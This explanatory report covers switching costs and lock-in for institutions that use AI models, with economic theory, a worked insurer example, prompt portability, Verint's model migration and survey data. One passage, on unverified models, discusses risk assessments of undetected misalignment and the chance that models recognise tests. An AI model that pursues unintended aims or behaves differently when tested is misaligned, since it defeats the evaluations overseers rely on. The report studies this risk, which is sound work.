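# Switching costs and lock-in of AI models and agents used by institutions

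## What does it mean to be locked in to an AI model?

An organisation is locked in when switching costs keep it with a supplier or product it would otherwise leave. Switching costs are everything the organisation must spend or lose to move, beyond the price of the new product. Economists built most of the theory from the 1980s onwards. Lock-in has become a question again with large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, because companies, government agencies and armed forces now use them for daily work. Many of these institutions rent the model. Their software sends text to a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. Views differ on how easily an institution can change models. One view is that it is easy, because sending the request to another developer takes a few lines of code. Another is that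 the request is the smallest part of what the institution has built, and the rest may be as hard to move as old software.

An insurer might use a model to help settle household claims. A customer reports a burst pipe and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The insurer's software passes these to the model along with the policy wording and several pages of instructions. The model returns a recommended payment, a reason code and a draft letter, which a human claims handler checks and sends. Programmers call the code around the model a harness. It gives the model instructions, context and tools, and handles its output.

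Suppose the model became unavailable overnight. The insurer would have to rewrite its instructions, which it tuned over months to suit that model. For example, page three might repeat the rule about the excess because the model tended to miss it on older policies. If the new model formatted its answers differently, the code that sorts the output into database fields would need changing too. The insurer would rerun a few thousand old claims to look for regressions, which are cases the old model handled correctly and the new one does not. Claims handlers would have to learn again which recommendations to distrust. Compliance staff would reopen their file, lawyers would ask where the new supplier keeps customers' data, and the insurer would lose a volume discount. If no replacement were ready by morning, the insurer would also need people who can assess a burst pipe from the documents alone.

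That list mixes three kinds of reliance. Version dependence is reliance on the exact behaviour of one model version. When the insurer's supplier replaces one version with the next, the contract and the bill stay the same, but the instructions were written for the old version, and the handlers learned where errors turn up by using it. Provider dependence is reliance on one company's models, tools and contract, whichever version is running. Task dependence is reliance on some kind of AI to do work that people or older systems can no longer do.

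An institution can have one of these kinds of lock-in without another. An insurer with a gateway, which is software that can direct a request to any of several models, might be able to drop a provider in an afternoon but have no staff left who can settle a claim by hand. A competitor with many experienced claims handlers could cope without AI, yet have instructions fitted so closely to one version of a model that every upgrade takes a month.

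### The switching decision

Products that are interchangeable before purchase can become hard to exchange afterwards. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) attributes this to the buyer having learned to use one product, paid to set it up, or become entitled to a repeat-purchase discount that would be lost by switching. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, defines a switching cost as what a buyer faces when an investment specific to the current seller must be duplicated for a new one. The insurer's tuned instructions are an investment of this kind. Its archive of past claims, with the correct payment attached to each, is not, because the insurer can test any model on it, which makes later switches easier.

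Farrell and Klemperer also separate learning costs from transactional ones. A buyer who has learned two products can switch between them without incurring the learning cost again, whereas a transactional cost, such as that of returning rented equipment, recurs with every switch. For the insurer, getting to know a second model is mostly a learning cost, though the knowledge goes out of date as models change. A termination fee is a transactional cost. Farrell and Klemperer mention in a footnote that switching costs can also arise between products of a single firm, as they did among IBM's computers until the compatible System/360 family, but they don't pursue the point because economists usually study moves between firms. The footnote matters a good deal for AI models because it describes version dependence.

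Whether to switch is an investment decision. Write g for the organisation's monthly gain from the new product, T for the number of months over which it will enjoy that gain, r for the monthly discount rate (money next year is worth less than money now) and S for the total switching cost. Switching pays if

g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)^T > S

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online reading guide, gives the same condition for a technology that many people share. Staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium unless the discounted gain from switching exceeds the switching cost. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by switching alone, even if another outcome would leave people better off.

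S has six parts, and it helps to estimate them one at a time. For the imagined insurer they might come to these sums:

| Part of S | What the insurer pays for | Next version, same provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Rewriting instructions and the code that handles output | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Retesting | Rerunning old claims and examining regressions | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Recertification | Renewed official approval, where a regulator requires it | 3,000 | 6,000 |
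| Retraining | Handlers learning where the new model errs | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Disruption | Slower claims and extra mistakes during the change | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Contract exit | Notice period and lost discount | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 25,000 | 60,000 |

Suppose another provider's model would save the insurer 4,000 a month. Without discounting, the insurer would recover the 60,000 cost of switching in 15 months. If it plans to scrap the claims system in a year, switching would save only 48,000, a net loss of 12,000, so it should stay with its current provider. If the system will run for five years, switching would save 240,000, a net gain of 180,000. Discounting at 10 per cent a year doesn't change either decision. The savings are then worth about 45,600 over one year and 190,000 over five, and the insurer breaks even after a little more than 16 months.

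The same insurer, with the same contract and the same offer, is therefore locked in under one plan but not the other. T is the doubtful assumption, because the gain ends when the insurer retires its system or when the rival loses its advantage, whichever comes first. Prices and abilities shift within months, so the current provider may well match the offer before month 15. Rapid progress in AI therefore gives institutions reasons to switch more often but less time to recover the cost of switching.

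Upgrading to the current provider's next version would cost the insurer 25,000, the smaller total in the table. If that version offered the same saving of 4,000 a month, the insurer would recover the cost in just over six months. The current provider starts with an advantage of 35,000 over any equally good competitor, and an insurer that takes every upgrade on those terms may remain a customer for years without ever making a decision to stay.

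The inequality describes task dependence less well. Going back to manual work would usually lose the insurer money each month, so g is negative and no insurer would switch voluntarily, however small S was. But a ban, a long outage or the discovery of a serious fault would force the insurer to switch and pay S regardless of g. It would then have to rebuild its manual fallback (the staff, skills and procedures for doing the work without AI) before unpaid claims piled up.

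Researchers can rarely observe S directly, so they mostly infer it from what buyers do. Farrell and Klemperer cite Greenstein's study of American federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s, which found that an agency was likely to buy again from its existing vendor even after accounting for other reasons the two might suit each other. They also cite Shum's estimate that switching breakfast cereal brands cost households an average of $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. The figure suggests that switching costs can be high even when the change is technically easy, although Farrell and Klemperer point out that such estimates wrongly treat buyers as if they never thought about the future. They write that "lock-in is seldom absolute", and most of the theory concerns how far a seller can raise prices before customers leave.

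### Path dependence and the QWERTY dispute

In the insurer's case, history matters only through what one buyer has already paid for, but it can also affect a whole market. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of railway gauges, which are more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines use them. In Arthur's model, a few chance adoptions give one technology a lead, and the lead attracts more adopters. The economy can end up on a path that may be inefficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change.

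The typewriter keyboard is a famous example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to explain path dependence, which means that events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome of a sequence of economic changes. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington's mechanics largely finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States can't have had many more than 5,000 of these machines, and competitors were already selling typewriters without typebars, some with a more sensible layout. Then touch typing arrived, and typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

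David found three causes of QWERTY's lock-in. The keyboard had to match the layout the typist had learned. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, which gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining typists was also expensive. He compared the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour, so that every red ball drawn makes red more likely next time. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour's share is certain to approach 100 per cent, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

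David went further and said that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His evidence was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard supposedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. By the inequality, almost any employer should then have retrained its typists. David explained that a business has little reason to teach a skill that staff can take to another employer, but a typist would only have had to stay two weeks for the training to pay for itself. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, offered the simpler explanation that the gain did not exist. They reviewed the records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. A later paper, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), concluded that the layout was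 about as good a solution to the problem of 1873 as its designers could have reached with the means available.

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future but disputes the stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. Examples of markets getting stuck in this way are scarce. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, who looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets in 2009 and did not find it. David himself wrote that his story was illustrative and left open how much of the world works that way. Given this evidence, it is reasonable to start by assuming that institutions will leave a clearly worse AI model once the gain from switching is large enough. Anyone who expects otherwise would need to support that view with measured switching costs.

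One of David's observations about the QWERTY keyboard holds regardless of which keyboard is faster. By the 1890s manufacturers could cheaply change a typewriter's keyboard but could not change what typists had already learned, so they adapted the machines to the typists. The insurer is in a similar position. It can cheaply redirect the request to a new model, but its handlers' habits, its tests and its approvals are harder to change. The rest of the QWERTY story applies less well, because it matters little to one insurer which model other insurers use.

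Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is also less reassuring when a defect is hard to see. An employer notices when its typists are slow, but an AI model with a dangerous fault may work well for years, and a buyer won't switch because of a fault it hasn't seen.

### What "unverified" means

An unverified model is one whose safety rests on testing and monitoring, with no proof that its behaviour meets a stated requirement. All large language models now in commercial use are unverified. If the insurer tries a model on 3,000 old claims and finds no serious errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about one in 1,000. At 200,000 claims a year, the model could still make up to about 200 serious errors annually. The calculation also assumes that next year's claims resemble the old ones and that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

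The developers' own safety arguments are also expressed in degrees of likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, states that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. If such misalignment were present, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

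Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it redacted nothing. Still, the reason they gave should worry an institution that plans to stay with one provider for a long time, because the next upgrade may remove those limits on capability.

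A guaranteed-safe component comes with a checkable proof that, under stated assumptions, it meets a safety specification, or with a proved bound on the risk that it doesn't. The specification is a precise, checkable statement of what the component must and must not do.

Verified components introduced later will have to replace unverified models already in use, so their benefits must justify the switching cost S. Suppose a verified component costs the insurer as much to run as its present model and reduces expected losses from bad decisions by 500 a month. If switching costs 60,000, the change would take ten years to pay for itself. Claimants would also benefit from fewer wrongful refusals, but the insurer has no reason to count that benefit in g unless a court or regulator makes it pay for wrongful refusals. Version and provider dependence raise S. Task dependence causes a different problem,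 because an insurer that can no longer settle claims by hand cannot switch off a model it has come to distrust while it waits for a safer one.

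## What has to be redone when the model inside an application is changed?

A programmer can change the model in the insurer's claims system by editing the one line that identifies the model in each request. That edit accounts for almost none of the 60,000 cost of changing provider.

Settings can cause problems as soon as the model is changed. Some models, including the three GPT models in Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), don't accept a temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists seven models whose default temperatures range from 0.3 to 1.0 and whose maximum input lengths range from 128,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

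The next part to revise is the prompt, which contains the instructions and worked examples sent with each request. Venkataraman and colleagues at Amazon divide a prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output, and the provider's own conventions, such as how to mark instructions. They found that the meaning usually carries over as written, while the structure and the conventions need adapting. For the insurer, the meaning would include what counts as storm damage, and the structure would include where the reason code goes.

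The output format can change too. A polite sentence before the payment figure is enough to stop the insurer's system, even if the figure is right. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Tursio, whose search product turns plain-language questions into database queries. After one change of model, the output began to include remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not interpret.

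A tool call is a request from the model for the harness to do something, such as look up a policy number. Models learn different notations for these requests in training. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes, for example, that Llama 3 has a special message role for tool calls that GPT models lack. The harness has to handle the new model's notation. Switching an agent also involves moving its memory and permissions.

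Many applications also retrieve documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. An embedding model, usually separate from the one that writes the answer, finds these passages by turning each one into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. If the insurer changes only the answering model, it can keep its document index. If it changes the embedding model, it must process every document again because the old numbers can't be compared with the new ones. An organisation that has adapted an embedding model to its own material also loses that work. According to *PromptEmbedder* (2026), existing methods require costly retraining from scratch whenever a new base model appears.

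### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on an organisation's own examples, produces the part of an application that is hardest to carry across. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W in the base model unchanged and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then runs on

W + BA

BA must have the same dimensions as W, and its entries are corrections to W's entries. Another base model may have matrices of a different size, and even if the sizes match, the corrections were learned for different numbers. *Cross-LoRA* proposes moving the adapter to the new model by aligning the main directions in the two models' weights, which needs no new training data, but the usual remedy is to train a new adapter. The insurer can do that if it has kept its training examples, so its archive of past claims is more valuable to it than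 the old adapter.

Soft prompts have the same weakness. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that an organisation trains and feeds to the model in place of written instructions. *Don't Start Over*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, reports that users' personalised soft prompts become obsolete when the base model changes. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), soft prompts moved from the image-reading model Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B lost most of their benefit. Having the old model describe each soft prompt in words and giving the new model that description worked less well than moving the numbers.

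### What a gateway leaves

A gateway handles the identifier, address and credentials, and may translate settings and tool calls from one provider's format to another's. It can't retrain an adapter, rewrite page three of the insurer's instructions, or find the claims that the new model gets wrong.

Venkataraman and colleagues measured roughly what an organisation loses by reusing its old prompt unchanged. Their task was to extract product details such as colour and screen size from Amazon's catalogue, using 128,000 labelled examples. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model finds. Amazon's Nova Lite scored 75.05 per cent with the old prompt, 76.50 with an automatically adapted prompt and 76.61 with an expert's prompt. The expert's prompt did not improve the larger Nova Premier's score, which was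 77.47 with the old prompt, 77.38 with the expert's and 77.94 with the automatic one. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adaptation added about half a point, and the cost of each request rose from 5 cents to 16.

These gains are small for the effort. Venkataraman and colleagues put manual adaptation at about 60 person-days per model, compared with two days of human oversight for their automated method. They give the same 60 days for all five models they compare, which suggests they estimated it rather than timed the work. At 500 a day, 60 days would cost the imagined insurer 30,000, well above the 18,000 it allowed for engineering, while two days would cost 1,000. If automation works this well elsewhere, prompt rewriting will become a minor part of the switching cost and retesting a larger one.

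### Verint replaces Claude 3 Haiku

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a complete model replacement at their employer, Verint, which sells software for customer-service centres. The system answers questions from supplied documents, mostly for staff while they deal with a customer, and handles 5.3 million interactions a month across six regions of the world. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement, and required answers in XML (a format that labels each part of a text), with a flag for "I don't know". Verint prefers that flag to a confident wrong answer, but too many refusals would make the product useless.

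| Step | What Verint checked | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in each region | Many models, leaving eleven |
| 2 | Whether the model keeps to the XML format | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
| 3 | Refusals and correctness, compared with the old model | Nothing yet |
| 4 | Any clear worsening in refusals, speed or correctness | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
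| 5 | Style, such as stock phrases like "according to" | Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on |
| 6 | Coverage of all regions and file types, then price and quality | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nova Pro, Qwen3-235B |

Vetting removed many candidates before anyone tested their answers. Some posed legal or bias risks, and others would have needed expensive dedicated hosting to keep data outside the United States. In step 2, OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models could not produce the XML consistently. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a similar problem, but adding a few examples of correct output to the prompt fixed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate but slow. Its median response time on Verint's own questions was 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the old model.

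Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files, which Qwen3-32B could not process. Anthropic's successor to the old model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the highest estimated correctness of the candidates, but it cost more than the old model and was available in only one of the four non-American regions that Verint listed. Qwen3-32B was in the lowest price band and was the only finalist that covered all four, including regions where someone would have to host it.

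Verint left Anthropic despite the current provider's advantage, which was worth 35,000 in the insurer's case. Its prompt and tests worked with several companies' models, so it could choose between them on price and geography. This is good evidence against strong provider dependence, but only for applications that take a question and some documents and return an answer. Version dependence still affected Verint. Casey and colleagues say this cycle of version changes recurs roughly every 12 months and affects every product built on the model.

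### Correcting an unreliable grader

Verint could not have people mark every answer from every candidate, so it used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as an automatic grader. Graders make mistakes in both directions. Write TPR (true positive rate) for the share of correct answers that the grader passes, FPR (false positive rate) for the share of wrong answers that it passes, and θ for the share of answers that really are correct. The observed pass rate is then

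observed = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

and rearranging gives

θ = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

On Verint's own customer-service questions, its best grader passed 90.5 per cent of the right answers (TPR 0.905) and 37.5 per cent of the wrong ones (FPR 0.375). If it passes 85 per cent of a model's answers, the share that are actually correct is (0.85 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375), or about 90 per cent. If it passes 75 per cent, the share is about 71 per cent. A ten-point fall in the grader's score therefore means a fall of about 19 points in real accuracy, and a company that relied on the uncorrected score would underestimate the fall by nearly half.

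The formula treats the two error rates as known, but Verint had only estimates. Its staff marked 54 answers from this test set by hand. Only 14 were wrong, and the grader had passed five of them. With so few wrong answers, the FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.58, and the corrected figure falls from 0.92 to 0.83 across that range. The TPR could be as low as 0.82, in which case the formula gives the impossible result that 106 per cent of the answers are correct.

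Casey and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method, which carries the uncertainty through to the result. The method draws a plausible pair of error rates, calculates how likely each answer is to be correct given the grader's verdict, and averages the difference between the old model and the new one. Repeating this many times gives a range for the difference, and no draw can produce a rate above 100 per cent. For Qwen3-32B on Verint's own questions, the estimated improvement over Claude 3 Haiku was 9.8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

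Oddly, the method starts by giving every answer a 50 per cent chance of being correct. At the average error rates, a pass raises that to 71 per cent and a fail lowers it to 13. A model with an observed pass rate of 85 per cent then comes out at about 62 per cent correct, compared with 90 from the simple formula. The method also shrinks the differences between models, so its ranking is more trustworthy than its percentages. But the ranking depends on the grader being equally error-prone with every model. If one candidate's wrong answers are more plausible than another's, both methods will overrate it.

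Verint also required confidence that a replacement improved on the old model, so it dropped Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B, although neither was clearly worse. Casey and colleagues concede that Verint may have eliminated some models unnecessarily because its test sets were small. Poor measurement can therefore raise switching costs by leading an organisation to reject suitable replacements.

### Regressions behind an average gain

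Verint compared averages, and an average can rise while many individual cases get worse. Xu and Wu measured how often this happens. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public items: 500 questions of graduate-level knowledge, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They sent every item to each model 50 times, 135,000 requests in all, and changed only the model identifier.

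The repetition matters because the same model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test that allows for the large number of items. To check the procedure, they reran it 1,000 times with the model labels randomly shuffled. For each comparison, they found no reliable changes in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles.

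| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better (%) | Items reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
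| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 |

When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 in the instruction test, the average score rose by 1.9 points, and a manager who saw only that number would approve the upgrade. But GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 34 of the 300 prompts and reliably worse on 25. If the insurer's 25 worse prompts were all about burst pipes on older policies, the whole decline would fall on one group of customers.

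The 3.9-point loss in the move to GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, came almost entirely from less exact formatting. The instruction test has a strict scorer, which checks the response exactly as written, and a loose one, which first tidies up surface formatting. Under loose scoring the loss was 0.04 points, so Sol followed the instructions about as well as GPT-5.5. Whether this counts as a regression depends on what reads the output. A claims handler would hardly notice, but code that expects an exact layout would fail more often. A programmer might recover much of the loss by making that code accept small variations in format.

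Xu and Wu also show that running each old case once is an unreliable way to find regressions. For each item and model, they picked one of the 50 attempts at random and compared the results with those from all 50. Across the nine comparisons there were 202 reliable regressions, but the single attempts changed from right to wrong in only 87 of them. There were 88 other changes from right to wrong, on items that were not reliably worse. At these rates, if the insurer in the opening example reran its few thousand old claims once, it would miss more than half of the regressions, and about half of its alarms would be false or doubtful.

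These rates are not forecasts for ordinary office work. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes fail, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. An easier workload would probably show fewer regressions. Xu and Wu also didn't adapt the prompts, and rewriting them might eliminate some of the losses.

### When prompts carry over

How much rewriting the prompt helps is disputed. At Verint, the old prompt, written for Claude 3 Haiku, worked "surprisingly well" on other models. Casey and colleagues tried five adapted versions on Nova 2 Lite and found no clear overall gain. The version from MIPROv2, a program that searches for better prompts automatically, raised estimated correctness on Verint's own questions by 8 points, but the gain vanished on a public test set. Part of the gain came from refusing to answer more often (7.5 per cent of the time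 instead of 2.1). A version from Amazon's rewriting tool did worse than the old prompt on the public set.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the consultancy Accenture, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They define the transfer gap as the new model's score with the old prompt minus its score with the best prompt they could find for it. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.70 per cent with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.47 per cent with its own best prompt, a difference of almost 11 points. The difference was only 2.4 points when GPT-5 was given a prompt tuned for Llama.

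Even with a transfer gap, an application can perform better after a change of model than before it. GPT-4o scored 91.10 on HumanEval, while OpenAI's stronger o3 scored 92.27 with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.37 with its own. A company that made this change without rewriting its prompt would have gained about one point and missed a further six. On a second set of programming problems, it would have lost about two points. Moving from GPT-4o to the weaker Llama model lowered the HumanEval score from 91.10 to 68.70, and rewriting the prompt recovered about half of the loss. An institution that has to accept a weaker model, perhaps because of a ban or a rule about where data may go, is likely to have the most rewriting to do.

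Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called PromptBridge. It finds good prompts for both models on some practice tasks, has a strong model summarise how the two sets differ, and uses the summary to rewrite other prompts. It beat the unchanged prompt in all 15 of their main coding comparisons. Other automatic methods gave inconsistent results. With a prompt from the optimiser GEPA, Llama's HumanEval score fell to 35.98, about half its score with the old prompt.

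Tursio's experience lies between Verint's and Accenture's. Its old prompts passed 100 per cent of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. Part of that fall was inevitable, because Tursio had refined the prompts until the original model passed every test. But the newer models also made real mistakes, with GPT-4.1 leaving out the sorting step in questions about "the last three months" and both models taking a column called TIMES_LATE to be about time. GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and guesses less at unstated ones, so Tursio wrote down the unstated rules and added examples, which brought the score back to 100 per cent. It then built a set of 110 test questions for the next migration.

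Experiments from 2026 suggest that heavy tuning makes a prompt less portable. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and tried each on other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 did better than with a one-sentence instruction, 16 did worse and two did not change. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model worsened the results of five of the seven other models, while a prompt from one of the weakest models helped all seven. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues ran a similar test on eleven models, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Using a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average, and about 90 per cent of answers stayed the same. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts tuned for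 one open-weight model kept their advantage on another, while others did worse than the untuned original.

Some of the gain from tuning a prompt is specific to the examples used for tuning and is lost on new ones, even if the model stays the same. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an average gain of 7.9 points on the tuning examples and 5.2 on new ones. Very short prompts can also fail when the model is changed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what each model still needed. Most of the shortened prompts worked on other models, but a very short one made for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other five.

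Prompts seem to carry over best when they state the task and its rules in full and the new model is at least as capable as the old one. A shared model family may also help. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues) found that models of different sizes tend to do best with the same prompts. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned on a Flash model raised the larger Pro model's score on one bracket-matching task from 72.5 to 80 per cent. Prompts carry over badly when they rely on the old model's guesses, on its formatting habits or on wording that a search program found by trial and error. The insurer's repeated rule about the excess is harmless, since it is true whichever model is used. The greater risk comes from rules that nobody wrote down because the old model followed them without being told.

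## How many organisations change models, and how long does it take them?

Verint changed suppliers and kept using its old prompt. There is a good deal of evidence that most organisations can do the same, which would mean that dependence on providers is weak.

Many companies now use gateways. Sri Lanka Telecom built one because cloud providers' frequent updates kept forcing it to rework its software. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* quotes the company's head of AI as saying it can now switch models and providers "with minimal impact". *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes Tetrate, a start-up whose gateway can choose a model for each request. Its co-founder Varun Talwar says some customers no longer care which model they get.

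Large companies usually have several suppliers already. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm a16z. Of these, 81 per cent were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. These companies have probably already signed a second contract and done a second security review, which are part of the cost of switching.

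Market shares have also moved fast. Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of the corporate market at 50 per cent in 2023 and 34 per cent in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes the firm's explanation that some companies had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BigDATAwire reported that OpenAI's share had fallen to 25 per cent by mid-2025. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic went from 12 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent of corporate API spending in 2026, while Google fell from 21 per cent to 9 per cent in the last year of that period.

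The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese model, to save several million dollars. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) cites this as proof that a large enough price difference overcomes switching costs.

### Companies that swapped a model

In October 2026 the trade publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether the company had replaced the model in a production system during the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Marshall reports that 47 per cent said yes. Those respondents described the swap as follows:

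| Answer | Share of those whose company swapped |
|---|---|
| Almost no effort, close to a configuration change | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (part of the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

The imagined insurer would be among the slower organisations. It budgeted 18,000 for engineering, which at 500 a day pays for 36 days, or about seven weeks of one person's time. The survey answers are less precise, since "a few weeks" of work could mean one engineer for three weeks, costing 7,500, or a team of five for the same period, costing 37,500.

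VentureBeat's surveys are also small. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* gives 101 respondents for the June survey in this series and describes the samples as self-selected. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in August 162 companies named a main platform for building agents. If October's survey had about 160 respondents, roughly 75 of them had been through a swap. The 70 per cent would then have a margin of error of about ten points either way, even with random sampling, and the 13 per cent would be about ten people. It is fairly safe to conclude that most swaps took weeks, but the exact shares could easily be different next month.

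The 45 per cent combines companies that rework their application for the new model with companies that go back to the old one, and the costs of these two outcomes differ a good deal. Reworking the application costs money, but the company gets the new model. A company that goes back loses the engineering time it spent, though it has that option only because it chose when to switch and its old model was still on sale.

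VentureBeat didn't ask what the companies had to rework, though it was probably prompts, output formats and fine-tuning. It also didn't ask whether they had a gateway, so its survey doesn't show whether gateways help. Talwar, who sells a gateway, concedes that Tetrate is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. His customers try the automatic setting on one team first, and adopt it more widely only if the answers are as good as before and the bill is lower.

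PayPal has changed the model in one application "many times", according to Ren Zhang, its head of AI product. It now does less fine-tuning, because each new model would need fine-tuning again. This sacrifices some accuracy now to make later model changes cheaper.

### What executives expect

Zapier sells software that connects a company's applications to whichever AI model the company prefers, so it gains when executives worry about depending on one vendor. Its *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* reports that 89 per cent of 500 American executives thought they could switch vendors within four weeks, including 13 per cent who thought they could do so within a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58 per cent of those said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected.

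At least 27 per cent of the executives had been through a failed or unexpectedly hard migration and still expected to finish the next one within four weeks. This is the minimum overlap between the 38 per cent of the whole sample who had had such a migration (58 per cent of 66 per cent) and the 89 per cent who expected to finish in that time. Zapier treats the two results as a contrast between confidence and reality. These executives may not have learned from the experience, or they may have expected the earlier migration to take three days and needed three weeks, in which case both answers are accurate and the migration was still fairly short.

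The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 1,000 senior executives around the world between February and April 2026. Of these, 71 per cent said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. Among those who had switched or tried to in the past two years, a similar share, 75 per cent, said it had been difficult. IBM has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells mainframes, software and consulting, and its report recommends mainframes and mixed public and private computing to companies that want to avoid lock-in.

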